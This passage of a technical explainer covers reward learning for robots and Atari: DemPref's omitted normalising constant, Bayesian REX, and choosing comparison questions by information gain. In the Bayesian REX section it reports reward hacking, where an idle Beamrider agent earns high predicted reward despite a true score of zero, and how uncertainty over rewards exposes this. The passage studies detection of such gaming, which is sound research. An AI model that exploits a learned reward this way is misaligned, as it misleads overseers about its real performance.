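Each answer to a comparison then multiplies the belief by the Bradley–Terry probability of that answer. This is the formula used for Atari, except that a separate rationality coefficient, β_R, multiplies the rewards, because people may judge more reliably than they demonstrate. The ball contains infinitely many weight vectors, so a program represents the belief with a large random sample of them.

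### A worked example

Suppose an arm has only two features, closeness to the goal and lowness, and the person's weights must be one of three candidates. With (1, 0) she cares only about reaching the goal, with (0, 1) only about keeping the arm low, and with (−1, 0) she wants it away from the goal. Each starts with a probability of one third. The arm can make three movements:

| Movement | Closeness to goal | Lowness |
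|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1 | 2 |
| Stay | 0 | 3 |
| Retreat | −1 | 3 |

The person demonstrates "reach", which has a reward of 1 under the first candidate, 2 under the second and −1 under the third. With both rationality coefficients set to 1 for simplicity, the published formula multiplies the candidates' probabilities by e¹ = 2.72, e² = 7.39 and e⁻¹ = 0.37. After rescaling, the probabilities are 26% for (1, 0), 71% for (0, 1) and 4% for (−1, 0), rounded to the nearest percent.

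Next, the person compares "reach" with "stay" and prefers "reach". Under (1, 0), "reach" is better by 1, so the probability of this answer is 0.73. Under the other two candidates, "reach" is worse by 1, so the probability is 0.27. The belief over the three candidates becomes 49%, 49% and 2%.

The demonstrator chose the movement that keeps the arm highest, and then chose it again over a lower one. Strangely, the formula still gives equal probability to her caring only about keeping the arm low and her caring only about the goal.

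### The missing constant

The error comes from the ∝ sign in the model of demonstrations. Probabilities over all possible trajectories have to add up to 1, so the full formula has a denominator, the normalising constant:

*P*(ξ | *w*) = exp(β_D *w* · Φ(ξ)) / *Z*(*w*), where *Z*(*w*) = the sum of exp(β_D *w* · Φ(ξ′)) over every possible trajectory ξ′

*Z* is the same for every trajectory but depends on the weight vector, so it doesn't cancel when Bayes' rule compares weight vectors. Both DemPref papers leave it out of their posterior.

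In the example, *Z* is 4.09 for (1, 0) and for (−1, 0), but 47.6 for (0, 1), because every movement keeps the arm fairly low. The probabilities of the demonstration are then 0.67, 0.16 and 0.09, and the belief changes as follows:

| Weights | Published formula, after the demonstration | Published formula, after the answer | With *Z*, after the demonstration | With *Z*, after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
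| (1, 0) | 26% | 49% | 73% | 88% |
| (0, 1) | 71% | 49% | 17% | 8% |
| (−1, 0) | 4% | 2% | 10% | 4% |

*Z* accounts for what the demonstrator could have done instead. Without it, a feature counts as important whenever its value is large, even if every alternative would have made it larger.

The published belief therefore depends on where the designer puts the zero of each feature. If the goal feature is a plain distance, which is never negative, even a perfect demonstration counts as evidence that the person likes being far away. With *Z* in the formula, adding a constant to a feature does not change the belief.

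This suggests a partial fix that takes little computation, which is to subtract each feature's average over the possible movements before applying the published formula. In the example, the fix changes the belief after the demonstration to 76%, 14% and 10%, which is close to the correct belief. It works because *Z* depends mainly on these averages when β_D is small. It becomes less accurate as β_D or the spread of the features grows.

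Hoegerman and Losey (2023) study the effect of omitting *Z* in general in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*. They prove that the omission is harmless for weight vectors of length 1 if the feature totals of all possible trajectories form a sphere centred at zero, but note that this is hard to arrange. Even this condition would not be quite enough in DemPref, because its weight vectors can be shorter than 1 and *Z* varies with their length.

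Their example is a robot learning whether to carry a cup horizontally or vertically. The rewards they chose give a horizontal cup −5 if the person wants it horizontal and about −1.57 if she wants it vertical. If she demonstrates a horizontal cup and the rationality coefficient is 1, the correct probability that she wants it horizontal is 95%, but leaving out *Z* gives 3%.

A robot arm can follow infinitely many trajectories, so nobody can compute *Z* exactly. Hoegerman and Losey compare two common approximations. One averages exp(β *R*) over randomly sampled trajectories and becomes exact as the sample grows. The other uses only the best trajectory and becomes exact as the demonstrator approaches perfection. They also introduce a more elaborate sampling method. In their simulations and user studies, it recovered people's rewards more accurately than either approximation.

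Comparisons don't have this problem. The person chooses between two known trajectories, so the denominator has only two terms, and DemPref includes both. That is why the single answer in the example moved the published belief towards the right candidate. With a β_D of 0.02, later answers can easily outweigh a bad initial belief, but that is because the demonstrations have little influence.

### How many questions a demonstration replaces

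Palan and colleagues tested DemPref in three simulated tasks: Driver, where a car has to drive safely down a highway; Lunar Lander, where a spacecraft has to land on a pad; and Fetch Reach, the arm task described above. They fixed a true weight vector for each task and had a program answer the questions according to it. Another program produced the demonstrations by searching for movements with a high true reward. The researchers repeated each condition eight times and measured how closely the direction of the belief matched that of the true weights, with 1 being a perfect match.

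| Task | Questions needed after one demonstration | Questions needed without a demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 10 | 30 |
| Lunar Lander | 10 | 35 |
| Fetch Reach | 10 | 20 |

A single demonstration thus replaced 10 to 25 questions. This is evidence that omitting the constant did no serious damage in these tasks, at least with one demonstration.

Three demonstrations were not reliably better than one. Three did better in Lunar Lander, but in Driver only during the first ten questions. In Fetch Reach, three did worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues suggest that good demonstrations are much harder to produce in that task, and that several poor ones concentrate the belief on the wrong weights. The omitted constant could have the same effect, because the error it causes grows with each demonstration. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Bıyık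 and colleagues list the right number of demonstrations as an open question.

### A study with fifteen people

The simulations show that a demonstration improves learning from comparisons. To test whether comparisons improve learning from demonstrations, Palan and colleagues recruited 15 people, six of whom had experience in robotics, and asked them to train a real Fetch robot. The gripper had to get as close as possible to a goal while avoiding a block and staying low.

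Each participant used two systems, in varying order. They gave five demonstrations to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a probability distribution over rewards from demonstrations alone, and one demonstration and 15 comparisons to DemPref. The researchers had chosen these amounts because the two systems learned about equally well when a simulated user provided them. Participants demonstrated by steering the gripper with a keyboard. The researchers then trained a policy in simulation on each learned reward and ran it on the real robot, with the objects in a different arrangement.

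Participants judged the DemPref robot better at the task and said they would rather use DemPref again. Both differences were statistically significant (*p* = 0.02). Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.30), although many participants had struggled with the keyboard controls. Several blamed the time DemPref took to compute each question, about 45 seconds, or more than 11 minutes over 15 questions. One participant also found it hard to tell what a comparison was about.

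In many cases, the robot trained only on demonstrations did not try to reach the goal. Palan and colleagues traced this to rewards that put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one test arrangement, the block stood closer to the robot, so moving toward the goal lost more reward than it gained. The researchers expect that better features and more varied training scenes would have helped. If the demonstration-only system used the same formula as DemPref and measured the block feature as a plain distance, the missing constant would have shifted its belief toward overweighting block avoidance.

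The study is limited because it measured success by participants' opinions and did not test a system that used only comparisons. It also set the number of demonstrations using a simulated user, which demonstrated better than most people can with a keyboard. This puts the demonstration-only system at a disadvantage, though a realistic one.

### Bayesian REX: a belief about Atari rewards

DemPref needs hand-written features, and nobody has a good list of them for Atari screens. The usual form of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is slow on Atari because it judges a demonstrated action by its value under each candidate reward, so it has to solve the whole game again for every candidate. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) reports that this takes more than ten hours of training per candidate.

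Their method, Bayesian REX, avoids both problems. It first trains a network on the demonstrations, using T-REX's ranking loss and tasks that need no reward, such as predicting which action led from one screen to the next. The network's last layer provides 64 learned features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, as in DemPref. Bayesian REX updates the belief using only comparisons between demonstrations. The likelihood of each comparison has a two-term denominator, so the method needs neither *Z* nor a solution to the game. With 66 comparisons, a laptop drew 100,000 candidate rewards in about five minutes. The workshop paper *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) had already presented the idea on five Atari games.

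Dropping the demonstrator's choices from the formula loses information when she is very good. In small grid worlds, ordinary Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning did significantly better than Bayesian REX when given more than five optimal demonstrations and no ranking. Bayesian REX always did better when the demonstrations were ranked and imperfect.

On Atari, Brown and colleagues used the same 12 demonstrations per game as T-REX. Agents trained on the average reward under the probability distribution beat the best demonstration in all five games and beat T-REX in three. In Enduro, agents trained on the average reward scored 488, while those trained on the single most probable reward scored 135.

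The distribution over rewards can also reveal reward hacking. In Beamrider, an agent that did nothing survived until the emulator stopped after about 100,000 steps. Its true score was 0, but its average predicted reward was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four ordinary agents. However, the predictions for the inactive agent varied widely across the candidate rewards. Their 5th percentile, the level that 95% of them exceeded, was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the ordinary agent.

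This test detects unfamiliar behaviour, which isn't always bad. In Breakout, an agent with a true score of 401 looked far riskier than one that never released the ball, because no demonstration had scored more than 32. When Brown and colleagues added one game from each agent to the ranking, the prediction rose for the strong agent and fell below zero for the idle one. Two well-chosen comparisons corrected the distribution, which fits the Atari finding that continued comparisons can repair a learned reward. However, the distribution covers only the weights on the 64 features, so it cannot represent uncertainty about anything the network failed to learn.

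### Demonstrations and answers as choices

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon and colleagues treat demonstrations, comparisons and other feedback as the same kind of evidence about rewards. They assume that a person picks an option from a set, with a probability that grows exponentially with the option's reward. To use a new kind of feedback, a designer has to specify the set of options and the robot behaviour each one stands for.

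A person making a comparison chooses between the two trajectories on the screen, while a person giving a demonstration chooses among all the trajectories they could have shown. The denominator, *Z*, therefore has two terms for a comparison but is intractable for a demonstration. Leaving it out means ignoring the options the person rejected. Switching a robot off is also a choice, between letting it finish its planned movement and having it stop where it is, so it gives the robot the same information as a comparison between those two trajectories.

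If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, their probabilities multiply, whatever their types, as in DemPref's belief over rewards. A weakness is that nobody observes the set of trajectories the demonstrator could have chosen from. A person steering a robot arm with a keyboard can't produce every trajectory the arm is capable of, and a model that assumes she can will lead the robot to wrong conclusions from the ones she didn't show. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrongly specified set can make the inference worse.

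Jeon and colleagues also tested when to request each kind of feedback. In eight small grid worlds, demonstrations were more informative early on, and comparisons became better once little uncertainty remained. Combining them led to better behaviour in new worlds than demonstrations alone, and in fewer steps than comparisons alone. They present this as support for starting with demonstrations and then moving to comparisons, as DemPref and the Atari work do. The result fits DemPref better, because the Atari work uses demonstrations mainly to train the agent. The experiment assumed that people never make mistakes, which favours demonstrations.

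Bıyık and colleagues offer a proof that demonstrations should come before comparison questions. A demonstration carries the same information whenever it arrives, but a program that has already seen it can choose better questions. The argument is sound for one question, but for a series it assumes that picking the best next question each time gives the best series, which is not true in general. In their simulations, starting with demonstrations was consistently but only slightly better.

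### Merging more kinds of feedback

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extends the same approach to ratings and emergency stops. It infers one probability distribution over rewards from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, with a separate probability model for each. In the model for stops, a supervisor is more likely to intervene the more reward the agent's mistakes have already lost. A neural network outputs a mean and a variance of the reward for each action, so no one has to supply features. A second network learns action values at the same time, which avoids solving the task again for every candidate reward.

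For demonstrations, MAVRL compares each action with the other actions available at that moment, rather than with every possible trajectory. This makes the denominator of the action's probability practical to compute when there are few actions, but it is only as accurate as the learned action values. On simulated benchmarks, rewards learned from several types of feedback outperformed those learned from a single type, and the resulting policies were more robust to changes in the environment.

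Baur and colleagues stress that nobody has to balance the different types of feedback by hand, unlike in methods that add up separate losses. But choosing the settings of the probability models still involves some of that balancing. For instance, a higher rationality coefficient for comparisons gives them more influence over the belief about the reward.

Other projects address DemPref's reliance on a fixed list of known features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) keeps the weighted sum, the Boltzmann model and the uniform prior, but lets people change the features by correcting the robot in words. It argues that language is a good way to specify which features matter, while demonstrations are better for showing how much each one matters. *Masked IRL* (2025) also combines demonstrations with language. It trains a single reward model that takes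 a person's instructions as input, so that it can serve people with different preferences.

People cannot express every preference by moving a robot, such as a preference about how objects should be arranged relative to each other. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) let people rearrange the scene while the robot's motion stays the same. A correction to the robot's path changes many features at once, but when a person moves only one object, that object must be the reason for the edit. They show that such edits can resolve ambiguities that remain after motion corrections.

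## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

A program chooses which comparisons to show the person, and most pairs of movements make poor questions. If one answer is already 95% likely under the current belief, asking yields at most 0.29 bits of information on average. DemPref therefore searches for a good question before each comparison. Ideally it would plan a whole series of questions, each depending on the earlier answers, but that problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. DemPref instead uses a greedy search, picking the best next question without considering later ones.

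### Volume removal

Palan and colleagues used an existing rule called volume removal. Picture the belief as one unit of probability spread over all candidate weight vectors. An answer multiplies each candidate's share by the probability that a person with those weights would give it. Before rescaling, the shares add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the volume that the answer removes. The rule looks for the pair of trajectories that removes the most volume even if the person gives the less helpful answer:

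maximise over ξ₁, ξ₂: min { E[1 − P(ξ₁ | *w*)], E[1 − P(ξ₂ | *w*)] }

E is the average over the belief, and P(ξ₁ | *w*) is the Bradley–Terry probability that a person with weights *w* prefers ξ₁. If the predicted chance of ξ₁ is 90%, that answer removes 0.1 and the other removes 0.9, so the question scores the smaller amount, 0.1. The highest possible score is 0.5, when both answers are equally likely under the belief, so the rule favors questions whose answers are hardest to predict.

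### Keeping the demonstration as an option

A robot arm has so many possible movements that the search for a pair to compare often stops at one that is only better than its close neighbours. Both movements may then be far from anything the person wants. Palan and colleagues address this with iterated correction, which reuses the demonstration. The person sees two new trajectories alongside her own demonstration, and the one she likes best replaces the demonstration in the next question. Every question therefore includes at least one reasonable option.

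When a person compares three options, naming only the favourite leaves out their view of the other two. Palan and colleagues therefore ask for a full ranking and model it as a series of choices, first the best option and then the best of those left. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and the rationality coefficient is 1, the probability of ranking the options from highest to lowest reward is 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. A ranking of three options can convey up to 2.6 bits, compared with 1.6 for naming the favourite.

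Tests of the ranking update in the Driver and Lunar Lander simulations used 25 questions and no demonstrations. Learning from rankings was significantly faster than learning from choices of a single favourite, and ranking three options worked as well as picking the best of five.

The test of iterated correction started the learner from either the best or the worst of 100 generated demonstrations. The table shows how many questions the ordinary version needed to match what iterated correction had learned after 10.

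| Task | Poor demonstration | Good demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | far more than 25 | about 20 |
| Lunar Lander | about 20 | about 15 |

The gain from iterated correction was larger when the demonstration was poor, and it was not statistically significant in Lunar Lander with a good demonstration. Palan and colleagues explain that volume removal tends to propose varied movements. A movement better than a good demonstration probably resembles it, so the search rarely proposes one, while a poor demonstration is easy to beat. If the ordinary version showed only two options, part of the gain may come from ranking three. The people who trained the real Fetch robot used DemPref without iterated correction, so no human user has tested iterated correction in these studies.

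### Why identical options get the top score

Bıyık and colleagues later proved that volume removal gives its highest score to a question whose options are all the same. Their version of the rule averages over the possible answers. Suppose a question has *K* options and the belief gives option *k* a probability *p*ₖ of being chosen. That answer removes a volume of 1 − *p*ₖ, so the expected volume is

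Σₖ *p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ) = 1 − Σₖ *p*ₖ²

The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest, at 1/*K*, when they are all equal. No question can therefore score more than 1 − 1/*K*. If the options are identical, a person chooses each with probability 1/*K* whatever her weights are, so the question reaches this maximum even though her answer gives no information about her weights.

The proof in the paper averages the squared probabilities over the belief instead of squaring the averages. The bound is the same, but that formula would give a question that cleanly separates the candidates a lower score than a question with identical options. The formula the program computes, given above, scores both questions equally.

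Despite the theorem, volume removal can still ask useful questions. Identical options only tie with informative ones for the top score, and DemPref learned well with this rule in simulation. But many pairs of nearly identical movements also score close to the maximum, and the rule does not steer the search away from them. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast to merge, between 20 and 30 mph. Halving that range could mean asking whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph, which she cannot tell apart.

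### Information gain

Their replacement is information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the weights. It can be written as a difference between two entropies:

gain = *H*(answer | belief) − average over *w* of *H*(answer | *w*)

*H* measures unpredictability in bits. For a question with two answers, it is 1 when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The first term measures how uncertain the program is about the answer, and the second measures how uncertain the person herself would be if her weights were known. A good question has a large first term and a small second one, so the person can answer easily but the program cannot predict her choice.

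Suppose two candidates remain, each with a probability of 50%. One is a person who cares only about reaching the goal, and the other is a person who cares only about keeping the arm low.

| Question | Goal-lover picks option 1 | Low-lover picks option 1 | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical movements | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Nearly identical movements | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.03 bits |
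| A high reach against a low rest | 95% | 5% | 0.5 | 0.71 bits |

Volume removal cannot distinguish between the three questions. Information gain ranks the question with identical movements last, and it scores the question that either person finds easy over 20 times as high as the hard one. It takes about as much computation as volume removal. Information gain has since become a common criterion. For example, the baselines in *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) use it to choose their questions because it is standard for learning from preferences.

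Its advantage depends on a good model of the person's mistakes. If people find certain differences harder to see than the model assumes, the questions will be harder to answer than predicted.

### Simulations and user studies

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: Driver, Fetch, a robot that tosses an object into baskets (Tosser) and an abstract linear system. Each rule chose from 500,000 random questions, and 100 simulated users with different weights answered the chosen ones. The program learned significantly faster with information gain on every task, and the users gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. The simulated users answered exactly as the program's model assumed, which real people would not.

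The researchers also let users answer "about equal". In their model, someone who sees two identical movements gives this answer 46% of the time and picks each movement 27% of the time. Because these answers are not equally likely, identical options no longer get the top score. Adding the third answer improved volume removal considerably, but information gain still did better.

The user studies had 15 participants for Driver and Tosser and 12 for the real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced them. On all three tasks, participants rated the information-gain questions as easier (*p* < 0.005). They also saw fewer pairs that they could not tell apart, but this difference was significant only in Driver and Tosser, not on the real robot.

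After the two simulated tasks, participants watched one trajectory optimised for each learned reward and preferred the one for the reward learned using information gain (*p* < 0.05). Bıyık and colleagues did not run this comparison on the real robot because optimising its movements took too long, so the evidence from the real robot covers only participants' impressions of the questions.

Bıyık and colleagues cite later research suggesting that easy questions can mislead people into thinking the robot has not understood what it has already learned.

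*CRED* (2026) also varies the environment in which the robot's options play out. In its user study, where participants were told what to value, the learned reward on a tabletop task had a median correlation of 0.97 with the intended reward, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other ways of generating questions.

### Should demonstrations come first?

Bıyık and colleagues' second theorem is that demonstrating first yields at least as much information as asking first. The proof splits the total information about the weights into two parts:

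*I*(*w*; demonstrations, answers) = *I*(*w*; demonstrations) + *I*(*w*; answers | demonstrations)

The order of collection does not affect the first part, so the theorem depends on the second, which is how much the answers add to what was learned from the demonstrations. The proof shows that answers add at least as much when the questions are chosen after the demonstrations as when they are chosen without them.

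This holds for a single question, and it would hold for a series if the program planned the whole series at once. But DemPref chooses each question greedily, and a series chosen that way can be worse than one chosen without seeing the demonstrations.

For example, suppose a robot has to learn whether a person wants its arm low and whether she wants it slow. Each has a 50% probability, independent of the other. The robot can ask "low?", "slow?" or "both?", and she always answers correctly. Without a demonstration, asking "low?" or "slow?" gains 1 bit of information and asking "both?" gains 0.81 bits, so a greedy robot asks "low?" and "slow?".

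Now suppose a demonstration raises both probabilities to 71%. A direct question yields only 0.87 bits, while "both?" has a 50% chance of a yes and yields 1 bit, so the greedy robot asks it first. Half the time she says yes and there is nothing left to learn. Otherwise the next question yields 0.98 bits, so the expected total is 1.49 bits, compared with 1.74 from asking the two direct questions.

Demonstrating first also yields less information on average. If a demonstration indicates each preference correctly 71% of the time, its four possible results are equally likely, and in the other three the greedy robot asks the same direct questions whether or not the demonstration comes first. The average loss is about 0.06 bits, which contradicts the theorem. The example also fits DemPref's linear rewards if the person has a weight of +1 or −1 on each of two features and a known weight of 1 on a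 third, all scaled to fit the unit ball. The "both?" question is then a comparison between two movements whose features differ by a large multiple of (1, 1, −1).

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that greedy information gain has no general performance guarantee, but they don't apply this to the theorem. The loss in the example is small, and their experiment suggests that order matters little in practice. On the same four simulated tasks, with 100 random rewards per task, they compared asking 15 questions after one demonstration with asking 15 before it. Demonstrating first was consistently but only slightly better, and the difference was smallest in Fetch. Leaving out the demonstration did much more harm, especially with few questions.

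The demonstration in this experiment was the best trajectory in the data set for that user, so the result is little evidence about poor demonstrations. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses that case. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. The robot's belief then includes a misleading weight for that distance, which the first questions have to correct.

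Their method sorts the features into three groups, based on the variation in the demonstrations and a language model's judgement of what is relevant to the task. It keeps its belief about the features the person taught well, erases its belief about those she neglected, and assumes irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses questions by information gain, which favours the neglected features, and the robot tells the person to focus on those features.

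In simulation, starting from the corrected belief was up to 30.8% better than the standard approach when there were few questions. In a user study, the corrected belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them worked better than using either alone. If the method wrongly classifies a feature as well taught, the person's answers after an explanation cannot correct a wrong weight on that feature, because the method assumes that she ignores every feature outside the neglected group.

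### When to stop asking

Every question takes up the person's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when even the best question has a negative value. Their third theorem is that this is the optimal time to stop. A question can only lose value as the robot learns more, so if no question is worth asking now, none will be later.

That holds for a fixed list of questions, but not if each question can depend on the previous answer. Suppose 90% of people have ordinary preferences, and the other 10% are spread evenly over eight unusual ones. Asking whether a person is unusual gains 0.47 bits. If we subtract 0.5 bits for each question asked, and no other question gains more at the start, the rule stops at once. But one time in ten the answer would be yes, and three further questions could then gain a full bit each. After the subtraction, the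 first question loses 0.03 bits and the later ones gain 0.15 bits on average, so asking is better than stopping.

The stopping rule worked well in simulation. The researchers assigned a lower cost to questions whose two options differed mainly in one feature, because these should be easier to interpret. They tuned the cost on 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 others. On all four tasks, the rule stopped asking questions close to the point where total information gain minus total cost was highest.

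### Why random choice is hard to beat with large models

Ibarz and colleagues chose their Atari clips at random after finding that selecting them by the reward model's uncertainty was no better. They give no reason for this result, but their setup differs from DemPref's in several ways that might explain it.

DemPref learns only a few reward weights, so a large sample from its probability distribution over them represents its uncertainty well. The Atari reward model is much larger, and an ensemble of a few networks gives only a rough estimate of its uncertainty. Better selection should help a great deal in Montezuma's Revenge, where most random pairs are ties. But a reward model trained on clips with hardly any scoring cannot reliably predict which pairs would not be ties.

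The Atari system also has to choose from clips the agent has already played, whereas DemPref can construct a pair of movements to resolve a particular uncertainty. Choosing clips at random has an advantage, since the sample is likely to include any reward hacking that takes up much of the agent's time.

The time needed to choose comparisons also matters. DemPref took 45 seconds per question. At that rate, choosing 6,800 comparisons would take 85 hours, compared with about nine hours to answer them.

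The selection rule may also have been part of the problem. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared five ways of representing a neural reward model's uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions each. Selecting questions by information gain did at least as well as random choice for all five. Selecting by disagreement between models, the kind of rule used in Atari, and selecting by plain uncertainty about the answer each did worse than random choice for at least one.

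Zhou and Biyik's own method tracks uncertainty in only 200 dimensions of the network's parameters. It can draw 100 sample reward models with little compute, and it trained about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks. It predicted preferences at least as well as the other methods. But policies trained on rewards from the active methods all performed similarly, so better predictions did not clearly lead to better behaviour. No method predicted crowd workers' labels well, which they attribute to differences between the workers' preferences.

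Theory for large models is also limited. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives bounds on the number of comparisons needed, but it assumes a linear reward layer on top of a frozen language model. That setting is closer to DemPref's weighted features than to a network that is still learning its features.

Actively selecting comparisons has mostly not helped in training language models. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation, collecting new comparisons as the models changed. Active selection gave no consistent improvement over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model needs only small adjustments, and that its own latest answers already make informative comparisons. The second reason could also apply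 to Atari, where every iteration supplies new clips.

Selecting pairs did help Gemma-2B, a fragile model. When it was trained for harmlessness on labels from a safety reward model, its accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with random pairs and stayed the same with selected ones. The drop varied widely between runs because random selection sometimes led to a collapse.

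Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, which picked the prompts on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in the model's implied reward. Such pairs should be easy to judge, but the model can already predict which answer will win, so a rule based on information gain might well have chosen different pairs.
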